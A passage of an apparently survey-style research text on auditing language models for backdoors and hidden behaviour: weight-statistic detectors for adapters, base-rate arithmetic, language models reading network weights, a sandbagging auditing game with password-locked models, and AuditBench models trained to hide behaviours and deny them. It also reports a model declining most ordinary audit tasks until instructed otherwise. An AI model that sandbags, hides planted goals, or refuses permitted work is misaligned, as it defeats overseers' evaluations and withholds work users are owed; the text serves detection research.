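Their detector, Z-PEFT, computes similar statistics for each attention head in every layer and also feeds them to logistic regression. They worked mostly with the Llama 2 7B adapters from a public library of 13,300. On new adapters with kinds of attack that were in its training data, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.9986. The table shows the average AUROC for Z-PEFT and two other detectors on kinds of attack not in the training data. PEFTGuard, an older detector, feeds the raw weights to a neural network.

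| Training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, tested on a different one | 0.872 | 0.815 | 0.479 |
| Three attacks, tested on a fourth | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

Z-PEFT performed far below its averages in some cases. Across the 12 pairs of attacks in the first row, its AUROC ranged from 0.601 to 0.996. In a broader experiment with many datasets and adapter types, it fell to 0.635 on one attack left out of the training set.

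The near-chance results in the last column are weaker evidence about unseen attacks than they seem, because that detector scored only 0.413 to 0.640 on three of the four attacks even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on the same attack. They also describe a version that uses five numbers per adapter instead of 20. The 20-number version could not run on this library, which stores only two of the four matrices it needs. Z-PEFT's drop from almost perfect to 0.872 is stronger evidence.

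A direction extracted from the weights for one backdoor may similarly fail to detect others. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction from the weight change that introduced one backdoor and used it to recognise prompts that triggered other backdoors, which is a different task from recognising backdoored models. Its average AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.63 across six models, while a classifier using internal activations scored 0.60 to 0.81. WeightWatch avoids this problem because it takes its directions from the audited model itself.

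### What a weight detector responds to

These weight detectors measure how an adapter differs from the benign adapters used to calibrate them. Poisoned training examples can cause such a difference, but so can many harmless training choices, so the detectors can also flag harmless adapters.

Three further adapters in Lelle's data had seen too few poisoned examples for the trigger to work, and it succeeded on at most 1.7% of attacks. All three still had a larger spread of norms than any clean adapter, and two had a larger spread than the average adapter in groups with working backdoors. The prefix test correctly scored one of the three as harmless. A platform might still want to know that somebody had tried to poison an adapter, but the norm does not show whether the attempt succeeded.

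The size of a change is also a poor guide to which part of the model matters. Of the seven kinds of matrix that the adapters alter, the MLP's gate projection grew most under poisoning, by 2.9%. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered attacks and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the gate projection's outputs in four neighbouring layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 10%. Replacing the down-projection's outputs cut it to 3%, although that matrix had grown by only 1.9%.

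Harmless changes to the training recipe can cause false alarms or missed backdoors. An adapter's rank limits how many singular directions its change to a matrix can have. Lelle set the norm threshold on adapters of rank 16. That threshold flagged all three clean adapters at rank 32 and none of the three poisoned ones at rank 8. Setting a separate threshold for each rank solved the problem, and an auditor can usually read the rank from the adapter's configuration file.

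The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, had a similar effect in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). The paper's weight statistic flagged every backdoor, but it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual rate. The original false alarm figure came only from models trained with one recipe. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught all 50 backdoored models in that experiment.

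Sometimes a new recipe reverses the ranking. When Z-PEFT was trained without any adapters made with AdaLoRA, a method that varies the rank from matrix to matrix, its AUROC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.263, meaning it usually scored the clean ones as more suspicious than the backdoored ones. Its AUROC was 1.000 when the training set included AdaLoRA adapters.

The two studies of adapters for small models found different statistics informative. In Lelle's study, norms separated the adapters almost perfectly, and most measures of concentration did much worse. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' data, norms were among the weakest measures, with an AUROC of about 0.6 on their own, while concentration, entropy and kurtosis reached 0.75 to 0.98. The adapters differed in task, trigger and training recipe, any of which might explain the different results. At least, poisoning doesn't change the weights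 of every adapter in the same way.

Output tests can also rely on a pattern that does not hold in new settings. STRIP, an established method, adds random harmless text to triggered inputs and relies on a backdoored model's labels varying less than a clean model's. In a small trial with three clean and three poisoned adapters, Lelle found that the poisoned adapters' labels varied more. STRIP's AUROC was 0.0, meaning that its scores separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction, so anyone following the published rule would have flagged the clean adapters as backdoored.

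### When few adapters are bad

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 adapters, 1% of them backdoored, and its detector flags 94% of the backdoored adapters and 20% of the clean ones. It will flag 94 of the 100 backdoored adapters and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 94 of the 2,074 flags, or about 1 in 22, will be correct.

In general, if a share π of adapters is bad, the detector catches a share d of them and it flags a share f of the good ones, then the share of flags that are right is

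πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With 1% bad adapters and 94% detection, the false alarm rate determines almost everything:

| False alarm rate | Flags among 10,000 adapters | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,074 | 4.5% |
| 6% | 688 | 14% |
| 1% | 193 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 104 | 90% |

Neither AUROC nor the accuracy figures for Z-PEFT show this problem. AUROC compares one bad case with one good case, however rare the bad ones are. The accuracy figures depend on a threshold that Pitzalis and colleagues set using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a platform would not know.

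Showing that a detector has a low false alarm rate takes many clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 50 benign test adapters for each model. Even if none of them set off an alarm, the rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a platform would need about 3,000 clean adapters with no alarms, and they would have to be as varied as the adapters people upload.

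Even the detector with 20% false alarms is useful. Among the 7,926 adapters it does not flag, only 6 are bad, or about 1 in 1,300, compared with 1 in 100 before screening. The platform can then run a slower behavioural test on the flagged adapters. If that test catches 83% of bad adapters and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's, it will flag 78 bad adapters and about 40 good ones. About two thirds of the adapters flagged by both tests are bad, but the two-step process misses 22 of the 100 bad adapters.

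Lelle instead proposes flagging an adapter if either the weights or the prefixes look suspicious. This catches more backdoors, but it also produces the false alarms of both tests. This rule suits a buyer choosing a single adapter for a sensitive task better than a platform screening thousands.

### Searching for the trigger

Finding an input that sets off the backdoor is a much more convincing follow-up to a flag. Trigger inversion searches for such an input, usually with a gradient-based attack. Lelle tried a simple version without gradients, which starts from 64 random prefixes and improves the best by changing one token at a time. It perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, and nobody had to guess the trigger.

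*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger effort, the TrojAI programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. From 2020, teams competed to detect planted backdoors in many kinds of models. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the teams had reference models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion took far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

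Finding an input that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that anybody planted a backdoor. The programme found that clean models often have "natural trojans", which are mistaken shortcuts learned from ordinary data. For example, an image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may take grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a weakness much like a planted one, so it matters to an auditor checking whether the model is safe to use, but it is a false alarm for an auditor checking whether somebody tampered with the model.

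Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any classifier can contain a backdoor that no efficient test with black-box access can detect. They also proved that, for certain simple kinds of network, detection can be infeasible even with white-box access and the training data. The white-box result does not cover transformers, so it does not rule out useful weight tests for language models. Still, no test is guaranteed to find every possible backdoor.

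A backdoor's secret rule is easier to recover when the model learned it from poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which the rule enters training only through the labels of those examples. If the model could learn the rule from them, an auditor with white-box access and equally many labelled examples can learn it too. But the auditor must first have inputs that trigger the backdoor, so the result does not help to discover whether a model has one.

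## Language models as readers of weights

Weight detectors compute a statistic chosen in advance. In 2026 researchers began to give a network's weights to a language model and ask it what the network does. A language model can choose a different calculation for each network and describe what it finds in words. But its output is sampled, so it can give different answers about the same weights.

### The MIT experiments

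*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read, edit and write the weights of other networks, which the paper calls weight-space programming. In one demonstration, the researchers put all 17,253 weights of a small network in the prompt and asked Astra, without tools, which game the network had learned to play. Astra correctly answered Breakout, with a stated confidence of 99%. The first application the paper proposes is "auditing without evaluation", in which an agent looks for hidden problems in a model without running it. This would be attractive for a model that might break out of a test environment.

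The experiments ran under quite different conditions. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) lists what Astra had available in each experiment, and *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts the experiments by strength of evidence. The table shows the experiments that involved an existing network.

| Task | Size of the network | What Astra could use | Result |
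|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 weights | Printed weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image model draws | 24,000 | Printed weights | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | Printed weights and a record of one failed run | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Find the copying heads in small language models | 7.2 million | Code run on the weights | 3 of 3 |
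| Pick the sycophantic one of two language models | 270 million | Code run on the weights | 0 of 4 |
| The same | 270 million | Code, and attention patterns on texts that Astra chose | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model's mathematics score | 800 million | Code, and up to 50 batches of practice problems | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra worked from raw weights without tools only in the first three rows. In the next two, it wrote Python code to analyse the weights, which amounts to an ordinary weight-derived measurement using a statistic Astra chose. In the last two, it also used results from running the model, so they are not examples of auditing without evaluation. Honnibal complains that the post presents these different techniques as one ability, and the difference matters a great deal to an auditor.

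The sycophancy test comes closest to a real audit, and Astra failed it when it had only the weights. Astra's three successes with attention patterns are weak evidence because, as Maier points out, guessing would produce them one time in eight. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained models, and Claude chose correctly from the weights in all six runs. But those runs covered only three pairs of models, and Kundu also supplied the vocabulary and the embedding matrix, which may have helped.

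### What a game network gives away

The game-playing networks are unusually easy to read. Each sees a 10 × 10 grid with separate input channels for the agent, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The prompt named these channels, so every first-layer weight can be matched to a square and a kind of object. If a kind of object never appears on a square during training, the weights for that input get no gradient and stay small. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore show where each kind of object appeared. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, mapped these sizes with three lines of Python. In the Breakout map, the paddle shows up as a line along the bottom row.

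Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days replicating and extending the MIT work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they report that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 runs. When the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their answers had come from the weights and not just the prompt.

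The team then trained networks on three games of its own. In its version of Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a hole and hits the mole by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid dodges bullets from a spaceship below it. Astra described the layout well but never noticed that the ship fires the bullets, and it called the game Frogger. Goworek and colleagues conclude that reading these networks mostly means reading the input layer. An auditor needs to know what the network's actions do, which Astra missed.

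### Looking for poisoned models

Goworek and colleagues also tested the auditing proposal directly. They trained small language models with 190 million weights, some on data containing poisoned examples that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger word. They told Astra that one of two models was poisoned and asked which one. Astra could open the weight files as plain text but could not run any code. In further tests, it had to choose between two adapters for a larger model. The last column below gives the chance of doing at least as well by tossing a coin in every run.

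| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| An adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning setting | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| An adapter with a backdoor, extra-high setting | 17 of 32 | 43% |

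The percentages in the last column make the successes look more general than they are. All ten runs in the first row compared the same two models, and the 32 runs on malicious adapters used only four adapters. A reader that picks the right file for an irrelevant reason may pick it in every run. The 10 of 10 result is therefore good evidence that Astra can distinguish these two models, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise another poisoned model.

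Astra's explanations were mostly wrong. In all ten runs, it pointed to a few special tokens that hardly ever occur in normal text. Their embeddings looked trained in the poisoned model and untouched in the clean one. Land and Bartolo's search for under-trained tokens relies on the same kind of difference. Astra took these tokens to be the trigger, but they more likely came from the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary, including special tokens. An attacker who used only common words in the gibberish might have left no such trace. Astra usually concluded, also wrongly, that the model poisoned afterwards had learned to stop writing early.

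In 64 runs on backdoored adapters, Astra never identified the trigger keyword or the planted behaviour, which was either inserting malicious links or refusing to help. It also did not describe what the lying and scamming adapters did.

These tests were also easier than a real audit in one respect, because Astra was told that one of the two candidates was bad. An auditor usually has a single model, which may be healthy. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, on both flawed and healthy networks. The networks, most with 433 parameters, follow a written protocol of four rules to decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but found only one of three hidden triggers and cleared only two of five healthy networks without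 being forced to answer.

Ordinary testing did better on these networks. A test of 21 of them, with about 400,000 requests each, took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. Testing worked here because the protocol supplies the right answer to every request, which is not available for a chatbot.

### Reading compared with computing

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separately tested the conditions that the MIT post had mixed. They simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage and trained networks to predict death within a month. They planted a threshold in some datasets, where risk rose once a laboratory value passed 6, and an interaction in others, where risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. The laboratory values had no medical meaning, so medical knowledge couldn't reveal the relationship.

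Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that imitated it. Astra had either the printed weights and no tools, a calculator that could run code on the weights, or the same calculator with access only to the network's predictions. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if the formula gave it the right sign and at least half its actual strength. In the table, a strength of 1 means the formula and the network agree exactly on the size of the planted effect.

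| Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Threshold recovered | Interaction recovered | Strength in the formula, relative to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Printed weights | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.56 to 0.91 |
| 1,217 | Printed weights | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.44 to 1.69 |
| 3,457 | Printed weights | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.00 to 2.39 |
| 3,457 | Calculator with weights | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
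| 3,457 | Calculator with predictions only | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.02 to 1.10 |
| 38,401 | Calculator with weights | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.98 to 1.08 |
| 38,401 | Calculator with predictions only | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.97 to 1.04 |

Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs with the calculator, including those on networks of other sizes and designs. It had no false positives in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

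Astra's replies show why it failed at 3,457 weights. It could not do its planned calculations by hand, so it worked out how the prediction changes with each laboratory value near one average patient and applied those slopes to everyone. This approximation adds up a separate effect for each value, so it cannot represent a risk that appears only when two values are high together.

The calculator worked as well with predictions as with weights because these networks are easy to explore by trying inputs. They have only 20 inputs and respond smoothly, so code that tries thousands of imaginary patients will find a threshold. Random inputs to a language model would almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. Liu and Yang's result therefore doesn't show that weights are useless for finding backdoors, but Astra's failure to find a trigger in the Turing Institute's weight files gives no reason for optimism.

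Liu and Yang also tried an audit on a network they had trained on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so that it underestimated this group's risk. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three in which it used only predictions, and got its boundaries almost exactly right. It raised one false alarm in six runs on an unbiased network. Of three other GPT-6 models, two found the group but put the age limit at 70, and one missed it. A script without a language model searched through combinations of patient characteristics and found the group in less than a second, also with an age limit of 70. The script was designed by people who knew what form the bias took, whereas Astra designed its own search.

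### What the controls rule out

A language model might name a network's task by recognising a familiar set of numbers, without working out what the network computes. Liu and Yang tested this by rewriting two networks of 105 weights. They reordered the hidden units and flipped the signs of half of them. The hidden units use the function tanh, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so

3·tanh(2x − 1) = −3·tanh(−2x + 1)

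If the weights into a unit and the weight out of it all change sign, the network's output stays the same. This makes a good control because it changes the numbers in the prompt but not the right answer. A reader that relied on the order or signs of the numbers would probably have given different answers. Astra's estimates of the planted effects hardly changed, going from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other. Karasan and Kim require the same stability of statistics. Here it was tested in a reader, but only on two tiny networks.

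The control does not show whether a reader correctly interprets what it finds. Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, using image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, which Claude Opus 5.5 read without tools. One had been trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude noticed from the output weights that the classes fell into these two groups. After Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude found the vehicle group at its new positions but still named the classes in CIFAR-10's standard order, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

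Claude had computed the grouping from the weights but supplied the names from memory. It made a similar mistake with a satellite image classifier that was 99.57% accurate. Claude described the images as animal photos, with 70% confidence, and identified the output for trees as "frog".

### Weight Oracles

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open language model, to read weights by feeding it the rows of a network's weight matrices directly, in place of words. In a first experiment, the model had to calculate part of a small transformer's output. Its accuracy did not rise above 45%, which it could reach without using the weights. When ordinary code did the other steps and the model only multiplied weights by inputs, a simulation of the whole transformer reached 99%. That fits Liu and Yang's finding that chaining many calculations together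 is the hard part.

Kabra and colleagues trained an oracle for auditing, which answers questions such as whether the weights suggest a shortcut from a particular input. The training networks had ten kinds of harmless oddity, such as dead neurons or added noise, and no backdoors. One oddity was fairly close to a backdoor, though, because it made a single token push the network towards a single answer. The oracle then scored 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. For each of four kinds of attack, the table compares the AUROC of the oracle, the norm of all the weights, and a statistic designed for backdoors that work through attention.

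| Backdoor | Norm | Designed statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| The same, trained to evade weight statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| The same, trained in very weakly | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |

The network gives its answer at the last position, so a trigger in the first position has to act through the attention matrices and leaves a strong trace in them. A trigger in the last position can largely bypass them. The designed statistic performs better than the oracle on the attack it was made for, but worse on the others.

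The oracle's AUROC was 0.81 on a mixture of all four attacks. In a separate, easier test with only the first attack, its AUROC averaged 0.93 over five runs, and it caught 94% of backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. The earlier example of a platform hosting few bad adapters used these rates, and most flags there were wrong. The networks are tiny, with about 2,000 weights excluding the embeddings, which were not part of the oracle's input. Kabra and colleagues expect feeding in whole weight matrices to become impractical beyond a few million weights.

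### The reader is a sampled model

Unlike m(θ), the verdict v of a language model that reads the weights is a draw from a distribution,

p(v | θ, instruction, tools)

so an auditor has to evaluate the reader like any other model whose outputs vary. In Liu and Yang's study, three runs without tools on the same kind of network put the strength of the same interaction anywhere between zero and 2.39 times its true value.

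The instruction had an even larger effect on the audit and repair tasks. When Astra's only instruction was "Answer the user's request" and it had no tools, it declined 17 of 21 such tasks. One reason it gave was that nobody can tell whether a group's predicted risk is too low without first choosing what to compare it with. That is correct, but a human auditor would choose a reasonable comparison and carry on. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling Astra to make such choices itself, state them and give its best estimate, it declined none of 24 tasks.

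Not all the answers were good under the new instruction, though an auditor who counted only refusals would have recorded an improvement. When Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise one group's risk score by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged, it raised every patient's score by 0.8. No smooth network can make such a sharp distinction exactly, and Astra had minimised the largest error for any patient.

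Asking the reader several times helps only with errors that vary between runs. If a reader has a 70% chance of being right on every network, and the runs are independent, the majority of 11 runs will be right 92% of the time. But if it is always right on 70% of networks and always wrong on the rest, 11 runs are no better than one. Kundu's results look more like the second case. Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts, or 70%, but it was right in 14 of 15 attempts on three of the games and in none of five on Ms. Pac-Man.

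A language model reading weights can give the same answer every time because it ignores the evidence. Kundu asked Claude which language each of three small text models had learned from, and Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. Only five of those runs concerned the English model. The other two models had learned from Python code and from Japanese in Roman letters.

An auditor can remove some of the variation by using the reader's answer scores instead of sampling a verdict. The oracle of Kabra and colleagues assigns a score to each possible answer, for instance 10.5 to "yes" and 5.1 to "no", and the difference, 5.4, counts towards the network's total. A reader that runs code can also save it for anyone to inspect and rerun on the same weights. The reader may still choose different calculations from one session to the next.

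It is safest to treat a reader's verdict as a claim to check. Nusrat and Nusrat ran the network on matching requests to test each of the 49 deviations that language models reported in their study. They confirmed 37, found 8 partly right and rejected 4. Such checks require running the network, which auditing without evaluation was supposed to avoid. A script can check some claims from the file alone, such as Astra's observation that a few special tokens had trained embeddings. Astra also inferred, mistakenly, that those tokens were the trigger, and a script cannot check that inference from the file alone.

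## What access auditors need, and which model they measured

A developer decides which parts of a model outside auditors can examine, and it can keep changing the model after the audit. An audit therefore depends on how much access the auditor gets and on whether users later use the same model the auditor measured.

### Two positions on access

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send prompts and read replies. An auditor with this access can show that a failure exists but not that the model has none. The choice of prompts also biases the result, and a developer who knows the prompts can train the model to answer them well without fixing the fault. An auditor with full access can alter the model's activations directly, or fine-tune the model to see whether a harmful ability that safety training suppressed comes back.

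Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect replies and look for pandering. Stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander would be that no classifier could tell from its activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, since a model can hardly adapt to something it doesn't represent. But a capable model will nearly always represent something so obvious, so this test would seldom provide that evidence.

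Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need access to the trained model, and that black-box access is the minimum. Knowing the training data, training procedure and architecture isn't enough to determine a model's behaviour, because the same data and recipe can produce models that behave differently. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every part as well. Black-box access reveals fewer trade secrets, works on any developer's model and requires less expertise. Cen and Alur accept that it isn't always sufficient, since it can't reveal a developer's intentions, for instance.

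The two positions are logically compatible, since something can be necessary without being sufficient. But Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues about what the answers to a limited number of queries establish. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Casper and colleagues hold that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries guarantees anything about the remaining inputs.

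The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. Cen and Alur write a requirement on a system f as g(f) ≤ 0. Suppose a hiring tool may select men and women at rates that differ by at most 5 percentage points. Then g is the difference between the rates minus 5. If the tool selects 30% of men and 26% of women, g is 4 − 5 = −1, so the tool complies. An auditor can estimate both rates by submitting applications drawn from a known population.

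Casper and colleagues also give the example of a limit on the greatest harm over a whole set of inputs. Random queries will usually miss the one prompt in a million that breaks such a limit. Black-box access therefore suits claims about averages, while their objection applies to claims that something never happens. Even for averages, the results are accurate only if the model behaves the same when it recognises a test, and if the company serves users the system that the auditor queried.

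### An audit with the weights in hand

Auditing games test these positions. One team alters some models, and a second team has to find out what the first one did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran on sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.

The first team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the input contained a "password". Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tests. Oak did worse only on hacking challenges whose tool descriptions were indented by the usual four spaces instead of two. The other three models were harmless, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

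A team of three or four investigators had the raw weights and a small reference model they knew to be harmless. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that check the activations for signs of deception. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

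| Model | What it was | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the auditors recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. Their percentages probably overstate their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one.

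The team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it on a single correct solution to a test question, which raised its scores sharply across the test. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. But training also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, so a rise doesn't prove that a model had been hiding ability.

The probes had pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the team didn't trust them. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and nobody could tell such false alarms from real signals. The team had useful evidence from inside the model but still reached the wrong conclusion. We can't estimate how often each method works from a game with only five models and one team, but the result does show that auditors can fail even when they have the weights.

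### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 game on hidden objectives, three of four teams detected that a model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward scheme. Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

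The test models were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess it. There were two ways of training in each behaviour and two ways of training against confession, which gave 56 models. The auditing agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It finished with ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, because a real auditor would still have to rule out up to nine wrong guesses.

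| Extra tool | What the tool needs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes raw texts for the model to continue | Control of the raw prompt | 58.0% |
| A helper model makes the model write the user's messages | Control of the raw prompt | 53.2% |
| A helper model chooses the first words of the reply | Control of the reply's opening | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated tester with standard scenarios | Ordinary chat | 30.9% |
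| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, but none of them can be used through an ordinary chat window. An auditor who wants to use them has to ask for control over the exact text that enters the model.

Without a helper model to write varied inputs, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. With white-box tools, there was a similar gap between the evidence and the agent's conclusions. One tool showed features about the format of programming-competition problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

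How the researchers had planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. This is expected, because such models can reproduce the documents. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

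AuditBench's results favour black-box methods and the British game's favour training, probably in large part because the hidden behaviours differed. An auditor can find flattery in ordinary replies by asking suitable questions. Cedar had learned to copy a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like a weaker model's, and reading more of them didn't help. Queries also work well when a model's behaviour is easy to explore. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra found planted flaws in 69 of 72 runs from predictions alone. Liu and Yang had earlier pointed out that a vendor would not have to disclose its weights for such an audit.

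### Adapters that make a model describe itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took roughly 600 altered copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor then adds the adapter to a new model from the same base and asks that model questions. The method needs white-box access because the auditor has to change the weights, but the evidence is still sampled text.

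On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. Since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best black-box tool, the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point.

With the adapter, Cedar and Oak claimed sandbagging-like behaviour in 33.0% of their replies, against 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag, but they never described what they did. Shenoy and colleagues used a different version of the adapter for this test after finding that it did better there, so the gap may somewhat overstate how well the adapter works. With the adapter, a reconstruction of the model from Anthropic's game reported 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them.

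These adapters tend to memorise the models they learn from. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) reduces this by averaging the weights of two altered models and training the adapter to describe both behaviours at once. Averaging provides new training examples without fine-tuning more models. On AuditBench, the method raised the rate of correct self-descriptions by 4.7 points.

### Successes from weights alone

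The successful methods that Taylor, Sheshadri and Shenoy and their colleagues describe all relied on prompts, activations or further training, and none used weights alone. This is only weak evidence against weight statistics, because hardly anyone tried them. AuditBench's tools did not include any, and the British rules barred investigators from working out which original models the five had come from, so they could not subtract the base weights, as WeightWatch requires.

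Because of the rule, the investigators missed that Yew was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that pass their input on unchanged. Comparing hashes of individual matrices would probably have revealed this within minutes. The investigators, who were 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, would then have known why it performed like a small model.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a more direct test from earlier work by the same researchers, in which a language model could run its own analysis code on the weights of one model at a time. It flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models and none of 21 clean ones. Two models picked at random would both have been backdoored 19% of the time. The auditing model often found the changed output, but did not call it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger.

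### From a file to a service

A result derived from a model's weights describes a particular file, but most people use a service, and the company can change its weights, system prompt, filters or software without changing its name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it the week before couldn't tell from the name whether their findings still applied.

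A matching hash proves that the auditor has the expected file, but not that the company's servers have loaded it. It also doesn't cover filters or system prompts. A mismatch may mean only that the company has rounded the weights to save money.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, propose letting outsiders verify a served model's identity. A name i refers to a configuration r(i; c), where c is the occasion, such as the time, user and region. The name is stable over a set of occasions if it refers to the same configuration on all of them. A safety claim then has two parts, that some configuration had a property and that the name still refers to that configuration. Even if the first part is true, it can be useless if the second is false.

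Researchers checked OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a code that the company returned with each reply to identify the configuration behind it. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, for a total of 69,600 requests, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The replies for every name carried many different codes.

| Model | Date in the name | Different codes | Share of the commonest code |
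|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | None | 137 | 10.4% |
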